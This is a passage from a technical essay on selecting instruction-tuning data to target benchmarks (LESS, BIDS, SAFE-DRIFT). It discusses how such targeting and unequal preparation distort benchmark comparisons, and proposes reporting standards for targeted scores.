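On the Tülu 2 pool, selecting data to match Arena Hard came within half a point of direct targeting on average. Ivison and colleagues conclude that a good query set can produce data that generalises to unseen tasks. The averages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because Arena Hard's biggest advantage is on AlpacaEval, which also consists of open-ended requests. Without AlpacaEval, Arena Hard averages 48.9, compared with 51.8 for direct targeting and 48.2 for balanced random data. Its small lead over random data comes from school mathematics, where it scored 36.2 against 21.8. It did worse than random data on MMLU and BBH.

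The weakness of targeting Arena Hard became obvious on Tülu 3, where the average score was 8.8 points below direct targeting and more than 7 below random data. It still gave the best AlpacaEval score, as before. TyDiQA and SQuAD account for three quarters of the gap to direct targeting. Ivison and colleagues do not explain why the average was so low.

One likely cause is the length of the answers. On TyDiQA and SQuAD, the F1 score penalises extra words. If the reference answer is "1905" and the model writes "Bengal was divided in 1905", recall is 1 because the whole reference is there, but precision is 0.2 because only one word in five matches, so F1 is 0.33. In pilot tests, Ivison and colleagues found that correct but wordy answers lowered SQuAD scores, so they added solved examples to the prompt. A model trained on data resembling Arena Hard may still have given wordy answers, since RDS+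 gives most weight to the end of an example, where the response is.

This can't be the whole explanation, because MMLU also fell, by 5.5 points, and its answers are single letters. The make-up of the pools may have contributed. About 94% of the Tülu 2 pool comes from FLAN or Open Orca, so almost any selection from it will contain many conventional test-like tasks. The Tülu 3 pool is only 20% FLAN and more than half synthetic mathematics, and it includes 235,000 WildChat conversations. Selecting data to match Arena Hard examples could therefore draw much more chat data from this pool, leaving less room for reading and multiple-choice exercises.

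The share of data selected probably isn't the cause. The Tülu 3 experiment kept about 20% of its pool, compared with 6% for Tülu 2, and a less strict selection should distort the data less. The base model also changed between the experiments. Researchers could separate these causes by training both base models on both selections and measuring answer length.

Experiments on mathematics data in *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) suggest, more generally, that results depend on the pool because selection helps by correcting a mismatch between the pool and the target. The experiments changed only the target used for selection and testing. When the target already resembled the pool, no method consistently improved on a baseline average of 17.2. When it differed, two methods that used target examples reached 27.1 and 31.3, while methods without target information did not bring large gains. If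 so, a query set unlike the tests can also create a mismatch where there was none, which fits the Arena Hard result on Tülu 3.

### Keeping one target from crowding out the others

If gains don't reliably carry over, a developer can target every task that matters, but this again raises the problem of sharing the budget among them. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used LESS to select one training set for seven benchmarks, including MMLU and BBH, with the same number of query examples for each. The pool was UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, coding and logic exercises, and the model was Llama-3-8B.

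LESS beat random data by half a point on average when it selected 5% of the pool, but lost to it by half a point at 10% and 15%. Its worst results were on BBH, where it scored 2 to 3 points below random data at every budget. In the first version of their paper, Dai and colleagues grouped the selected examples by the benchmark each would help most, by LESS's estimate. At the 10% budget, 9,304 examples, almost a third of the total, were matched to MMLU, and only 280 to IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a word limit. Yet the model trained on this selection scored 64.7 on MMLU, slightly below the 64.9 from random data.

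The scores for MMLU were high across the whole pool, so they were of little use for identifying useful examples. Answer length partly explains this. Across six of the seven benchmarks, those with shorter answers had higher average scores (a correlation of −0.77), and MMLU has the shortest answers. Cosine similarity ignores a gradient's length, so it should have prevented this, but Dai and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens may also bias the gradient's direction. Within single benchmarks, however, they found no clear relation between answer length and score.

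Their remedy, BIDS, first puts the scores on a common scale. If Aᵢⱼ is the score of candidate i for query example j, BIDS replaces it with

A′ᵢⱼ = (Aᵢⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of all candidates' scores for that query example. A high value now means that a candidate is unusually good for this example, not that the example gives everyone high scores.

BIDS then chooses candidates one at a time. For each query example, it compares a candidate's score with the average score of the data already selected, and it picks the candidate that exceeds the average by the most on any one example. Suppose the selected data averages 2.0 for a mathematics question and 0.5 for an instruction-following one. A candidate that scores 2.2 on the mathematics question exceeds the average by 0.2, while one that scores 1.5 on the instruction-following question exceeds it by 1.0,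 so BIDS picks the second.

| Share of pool selected | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

BIDS had the best average at each budget, and it also matched or beat the other methods with Mistral-7B-v0.3. When Dai and colleagues removed the one-at-a-time step, the Llama average fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and removing the rescaling too lowered it by up to 0.7 more. But much of the improvement over random data came from IFEval. At the 10% budget, the IFEval score was 17.8 with random data and 23.4 with BIDS, which accounts for about two thirds of the total gain over the seven benchmarks. At 15%, the other six benchmarks together were slightly worse than with random data, and BBH was 1.5 points lower.

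All seven benchmarks had examples in the query set, so these experiments measure balance among targets. They don't show how BIDS affects performance on tasks outside the query set.

### Putting a limit on side effects

A developer may also want to improve one task without training for the others, provided they don't get worse. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, add this condition to the selection itself. Their method takes a second set of prompts, the reference set, on which the model's behaviour should stay as it is. It measures drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions on these prompts before and after training. For a small parameter change Δθ, the drift is approximately

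½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The matrix F, called the Fisher information, records how strongly the predictions on the reference prompts react to a change in each direction. If g is the gradient of the loss on the target task, the method looks for the change that

maximises −gᵀΔθ, subject to ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

The expression to maximise is the predicted fall in target loss. The permitted drift is ρ, and ε keeps the step small enough for the approximations to hold. When both limits matter, the best change points in the direction −(F + αI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix and α depends on the two limits. If ρ is very large, the drift limit has no effect and the direction is −g, which is the idea behind LESS.

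In an example model with two parameters, a change in the first causes 25 times as much drift as the same change in the second, and both would help the target equally. Plain gradient descent changes both by the same amount. With α = 1, the safer direction changes the second parameter 13 times as much as the first. For steps of equal length, the safer direction reduces the drift by 91% and the predicted gain on the target by only 24%. SAFE-DRIFT then selects the training examples whose combined effect comes closest to the safer step.

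Jung and colleagues tested the method on four combinations of pool, target and reference set, using 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models and three runs for each combination. In one, they selected 5% of 100,000 FLAN examples to improve IFEval, with MMLU as the reference. In another, they selected a quarter of a pool of medical questions to improve MedQA, a medical exam. The references for that one included TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The table gives changes from the untrained base model in percentage points.

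| Pool | Benchmark | Role | Random | LESS | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | IFEval | Target | +3.5 | +2.2 | +4.1 |
| FLAN | MMLU | Reference | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Medical questions | MedQA | Target | +3.3 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| Medical questions | TruthfulQA | Reference | −6.9 | −6.2 | −3.8 |

In the FLAN experiment, which is closest to the usual work with LESS, SAFE-DRIFT had the best IFEval score but preserved the MMLU score no better than LESS did. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which is about 2 points on IFEval. The effect is clearer in the medical experiment, where SAFE-DRIFT lost much less on TruthfulQA than LESS or random data did, but gained less than half as much on MedQA as random data.

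Jung and colleagues could detect this conflict in the gradients before training. In the medical pool, 77% of the candidates would have helped the target partly by moving the model's weights in directions to which the reference tasks are sensitive, compared with 8% in a pool of empathetic conversations chosen to improve emotional support. With the empathetic pool, every selection method raised scores on MMLU and school mathematics, and SAFE-DRIFT raised them most. Jung and colleagues attribute this to knowledge and social reasoning that the tasks share. But such conversations seem unlikely to teach arithmetic, so a change in how the model presents its answers may be just as likely an explanation.

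SAFE-DRIFT relies on the developer to name the behaviour worth protecting, and its inventors acknowledge that drift may go unnoticed if the reference set leaves something out. In the medical experiment, however, scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, stayed above the base model's even when BBQ was not in the reference set, which is one sign of wider protection. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, the versions with mixed reference sets did about as well as methods with no drift limit.

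## What a targeted model's score says about general capability

A developer who selects training data for TyDiQA and then sees a higher score on it could draw any of three conclusions. The narrowest is that the model will do better on new questions from the same source, graded the same way. A broader one is that it has become better at this kind of task, for example at finding answers in company reports or giving them in full sentences. The broadest is that it has become more capable in general.

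If the test questions stay out of the training data, a targeted model's score still measures how well it answers new questions from that benchmark. A high score also makes it plausible that the model is good at that kind of task more broadly, but confirming this requires testing the same skill with other documents or another answer format.

Targeting a benchmark most weakens the conclusion about general ability, because that conclusion rests on a correlation. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, since more training and better data usually improve many skills together. Similarly, a teacher might use a vocabulary test to estimate how much pupils read. If a pupil memorizes the tested words, the score still shows that the pupil knows them, but it is hardly evidence of wide reading. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports a similar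 case among three filtered models, where the model with the best average on the targeted benchmarks had the worst average on the others.

### The same preparation for older and newer models

In 2024 Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much unequal preparation had distorted comparisons between models. They used 56 base models, trained between 2021 and 2024, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023 because around then developers began to describe practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining or rewriting pretraining text as questions and answers. The models are old by 2026 standards, but the experiment still directly tests how such preparation affects a score.

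Models trained with more compute usually score higher, so the researchers fitted a formula that takes this into account:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy and C is pretraining compute, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The constant c marks the compute below which models do no better than random guessing, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same compute.

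The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same training on the task before testing it. They used three passes over about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and over about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and the lead disappeared.

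| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap before equal training (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older base models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without extra task training | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without extra task training | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older chat models | MMLU | 6.3 | 0.1 |
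| Newer and older chat models | GSM8K | 15.4 | 2.7 |

The experiment that used only older models is the closest to targeted selection. The researchers trained copies of these models once on the task data and left the originals unchanged, which produced score gaps like those between newer and older models. When they trained both groups further on the same data, the gaps almost vanished.

These results concern progress per unit of compute. Newer models could still be better because their developers used more compute to train them. The method also assumes that the shared training is long enough that more of it would make little difference. Otherwise, a model that started with more of this training would keep part of its lead. Older models caught up, which suggests that the shared training was long enough.

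The training settings might also have suited the older models better. The usual learning rate lowered the accuracy of several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, so the researchers used a smaller one for them. When they used the best of five learning rates for the newer models only, the MMLU gap stayed at half a point.

Giving every model the same training before testing also changed their ranking. On MMLU, models moved by 4.8 places on average, and one moved by 16. Before this training, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families scored similarly for the same compute.

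### What the answer letters contribute on MMLU

Evaluators normally score a model's choice of letter on MMLU, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also scored the models on full answers, a method called cloze evaluation. For the question about how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to "75", "76", "22" and "23" as continuations.

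When the evaluation used answer letters, newer models led older ones by 6.8 points in this comparison. When it used full answers, they led by only 0.8, so almost nine tenths of the lead depended on the format. Scores also vary less between models with full answers, which would shrink any gap somewhat, but probably not by that much. The researchers conclude that newer models did better on MMLU largely because they were better at multiple-choice questions, not because they knew more.

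The researchers then ran the test in the other direction, using the science test ARC-Challenge and the common-sense test HellaSwag, which normally use full answers. In that format, newer and older models differed by at most 1.2 points. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Training every model on multiple-choice questions reduced both gaps to 1.4 points or less. If newer models had led because they had memorised the questions, they should have had an advantage in both formats.

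Practice with the multiple-choice format could account for the whole gain from LESS on MMLU. LESS selected mostly multiple-choice data for this target, which raised Llama-2-7B's score 4.6 points above the base model's. Llama-2-7B is one of the older models in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, where training on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks brought an average gain of 8.6 points. Random data also contains some of this practice, so a more useful check would be to score the LESS model and the random baseline on full answers and see whether LESS keeps its lead.

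Scores based on full answers also depend on more than knowledge. A model may assign a low probability to a correct answer because it is long or oddly worded, and a question such as "Which of the following is true?" makes no sense without its options. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives further evidence that answering in a particular format is partly a separate skill. The paper tracked when one model became able to use facts in different kinds of tasks during pretraining. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000. Multiple-choice questions with a negation took 868,000 steps.

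Using a format correctly is arguably a real ability. Much software needs a model to return a single label, date or code, and a model that knows the answer but can't give it in that form is of little use there. Learning the task itself is arguably a real ability too. Spiesberger and colleagues, in *Soft Contamination*, use the term "shallow generalization" for cases where training on near-copies of some benchmark items helps a model with other items of the same task. This is still generalisation, and it helps a user who has many such items to process.

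Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a similar concession, using the example of the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it.

A targeted model's higher score is evidence that it is better at the kind of task tested, but not that it is more capable in general, because the skill is too easy to acquire. Before extra training, older models needed about 10²² operations of pretraining to do better than guessing on MMLU, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After training on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, they needed only 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the scale of Pythia 410M. Few people would expect the smaller model, with a seventeenth of the parameters, to match the larger one on other tasks.

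### Ranking models by what they can learn

In *Train-before-Test*, Zhang and colleagues turned equal preparation into a general method. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training data, which gave 1,464 trained models. They chose the best version of each on a validation set, then tested it. They call the result the model's potential, as opposed to its performance as released.

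They compared the rankings from each pair of benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 for models as released, which Zhang (2026) calls "a modest correlation at best", and 0.76 after equal preparation. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before equal preparation and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

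Equal preparation therefore makes one benchmark score a better guide to the others. Zhang and colleagues also found that a single factor explained 70% of the variation in scores between models as released and 86% after equal preparation. This factor rose with pretraining compute. They suggest that much of the remaining variation between the released models came from differences in how well developers had prepared them for particular tasks.

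The agreement may look stronger in this study than it would be in practice, for two reasons. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so part of the agreement only means that large models beat small ones. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where training had odd effects, for example where more than a fifth of the models didn't improve. Leaving them out is reasonable if the training failed for technical reasons, but it also removes cases where the method may not work.

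Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who worked on both studies, develops the wider argument in a book on benchmarks that Princeton University Press scheduled for October 2026. He argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, not the scores themselves. Targeted selection is a problem for this view because a developer can use it to raise one model in one ranking while the other models stay the same.

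### What equal preparation can and cannot repair

The 24 benchmarks do not include TyDiQA, MMLU or BBH. TyDiQA would easily qualify, but MMLU and BBH lack large training sets, so researchers have to use questions from other benchmarks as training data instead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used their multiple-choice data to prepare models for BBH, the lead of newer models fell only from 2.5 to 1.5 points, although the remaining lead was no longer statistically significant.

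The choice of training data can also affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They also point out that the substitute training data for MMLU is mostly reading comprehension, whereas MMLU tests knowledge.

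Their alternative needs only one example with a correct answer. They first use reinforcement learning on this example, rewarding the model for correct answers so that it learns what the task requires. Then they have the model answer each benchmark question several times and reward the answer it gives most often. If it answers 12 in five of eight attempts, they reward those five attempts, whether or not 12 is correct. Changing the starting example moved the MATH500 score by less than a point.

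Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. Some of that lead may reflect differences in prompts and grading, because the scores come from several papers. After equal preparation, the lead almost vanished, but the versions trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept a consistent advantage. A lead that remains after equal preparation is better evidence of a lasting improvement.

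This method may amount to training the model on the test questions, even if it never sees the answers. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores were nearly the same.

A model trained on data selected by LESS and one trained on random data start from the same base model. If both then trained on 100,000 more multiple-choice questions, their MMLU scores would probably end up close together, as they did for the older models with and without extra practice. The comparison would be fair, but it would mostly measure their shared base model. It would show whether selection had produced a better starting point for further training, not whether it had produced a better model to use now.

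A developer who wants answers from Bengali documents needs the second kind of information. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend keeping direct tests for judging whether a model is ready for use.

Giving every model the same training before a test can hide damage. Suppose that training for TyDiQA makes a model worse at arithmetic. If the evaluator trains every model on arithmetic before an arithmetic test, the affected model may recover and score as well as the others. People using the released model, which lacks this extra training, would still get wrong sums. Side effects therefore show up only when researchers test the released model on tasks they did not target.

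The method is also less suited to data selection during pretraining, as with BETR. Two models trained on different web pages may have learned different things, and brief multiple-choice training can't teach a model whole subjects that were missing from its pretraining data. A score gap that remains after both models get the same training could therefore reflect a real difference in knowledge. But that difference would be in the subjects on the test, so other tests would have to confirm it before anyone could call it general.

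There are also practical limits. Some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, training all the models took about 10,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 400 for running the benchmarks.

### What a newer target changes

Nayak and colleagues left MMLU out of their main experiments in 2026 because they considered it "largely saturated", which made trends hard to see. Their main model, Llama-2-7B, gets fewer than half of MMLU's questions right without instruction tuning, so saturation in the usual sense of scores close to the maximum can't be the whole problem. The larger difficulty for this model is that different selections barely change its score, as in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues.

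BIG-Bench Extra Hard also replaced each of BBH's 23 tasks with a harder one in 2025, because the best models had nearly solved many of the originals. But the smaller models used in selection research still have room to improve. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 60 and 75 on both BBH and TyDiQA when trained on the best selections of Ivison and colleagues.

Nayak and colleagues used MMLU-Pro instead of MMLU. Its questions are harder and have up to ten options, so guessing yields about 10% instead of 25%. They used 70 query examples and 12,032 test questions. The MMLU-Pro prompts contained no solved examples, whereas on BBH and TyDiQA the query examples were also used as examples in the prompt. A lead on MMLU-Pro therefore can't come from a better fit between the selected data and the prompt.

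A harder benchmark makes differences between models easier to see, but preparation still affects the scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, replaced most of the benchmarks on its public leaderboard in June 2024, partly because of signs of contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested their models on five of the new benchmarks, including GPQA, which consists of very difficult science questions, and a mathematics test that uses the hardest level of a competition set.

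| Benchmark | Lead of newer models (points) | Gap after equal training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Newer models led on all five benchmarks. Their leads were smaller than on MMLU, but so was the range between the best and worst models' scores. The lead was 13.7% of that range on MMLU-Pro and 15.3% on MMLU. The leaderboard's organisers had considered GPQA and MuSR free of contamination, and the gaps on both disappeared after training on other multiple-choice questions. Practice with this kind of question is therefore a likelier cause of the gaps than leaked test items.

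On MMLU-Pro the gap remained significant, perhaps because the shared training mostly used questions with four options, which gave the models little practice in choosing letters after D. On a version of MMLU-Pro cut down to four options, newer models led by 4.9 points before the training and by a non-significant 1.6 after it. Preparation for one multiple-choice format may therefore not fully carry over to another.

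A new benchmark helps most before researchers use its examples to select training data. After that, its score has the same limits as the old benchmark's. Benchmark scores may be of little help in comparing the strongest models. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, recalls that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with tiny differences on the main benchmarks. Those scores did not settle which model to use, and people found the important differences by using both.

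### What to report about a targeted model

To judge a targeted score, readers need to know how the developer obtained it. The table applies a possible reporting standard to the best-known TyDiQA result, from LESS with Llama-2-7B.

| What to report | LESS on TyDiQA |
|---|---|
| Query set and its other uses | 9 examples, which also appear in the test prompt and help to choose the checkpoint |
| Base-model score | 46.4 |
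| Score with the same amount of random data | 52.7 |
| Score with selected data | 56.2 |
| Scores of the same model on untargeted tasks | None reported |
| Result on a benchmark that influenced no decision | None reported |

A benchmark's name is not enough to identify the query set. "Targeting MMLU" means using 285 prompt examples in LESS, but thousands of training questions from ten benchmarks in the main version of BETR. Even for BBH, Xia and colleagues used 69 examples and Nayak and colleagues used 81, because they counted its tasks differently. If papers published their exact examples, readers would know which ones were used and could repeat the selection with different ones.

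Both baselines belong in the report. For example, without the base model's score, readers of the LESS results on MMLU could not tell that two of the three models got worse.

Untargeted tasks should include one that tests the same skill in another form and several that have little to do with the target. For a model trained for TyDiQA, these might be a reading test with full-sentence answers, plus mathematics and coding. Separate scores are more useful than a single combined ranking. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt warns that such a ranking becomes more sensitive to irrelevant changes as its tasks become more varied. For example, adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones.

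Developers should also report how much the training data overlaps with the test. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that most models have no public figures on this, and outsiders can't produce them without access to the data. Researchers who select from a public pool have that access and can check the few thousand examples they chose.

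The strictest requirement is to keep one benchmark out of every decision. The developer must not use its examples in the query set, or its scores to choose the budget, the checkpoint, the selection method or which result to publish. For example, a team could select data with TyDiQA examples, compare methods on BBH and run MMLU-Pro only after the model is finished.

Some developers already work this way. The Tülu 3 team divided its benchmarks into a development group, which included MMLU and BBH, and an unseen group, which included MMLU-Pro. It consulted only the development group when choosing data and training methods. The Apple team's tests on Noncore serve a similar purpose for models that target Core, although the team used Noncore examples to select data for other models in the same project.

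If developers change the training data in response to a poor result on a previously untouched benchmark, that benchmark has become part of development, and they need another one for the next model.
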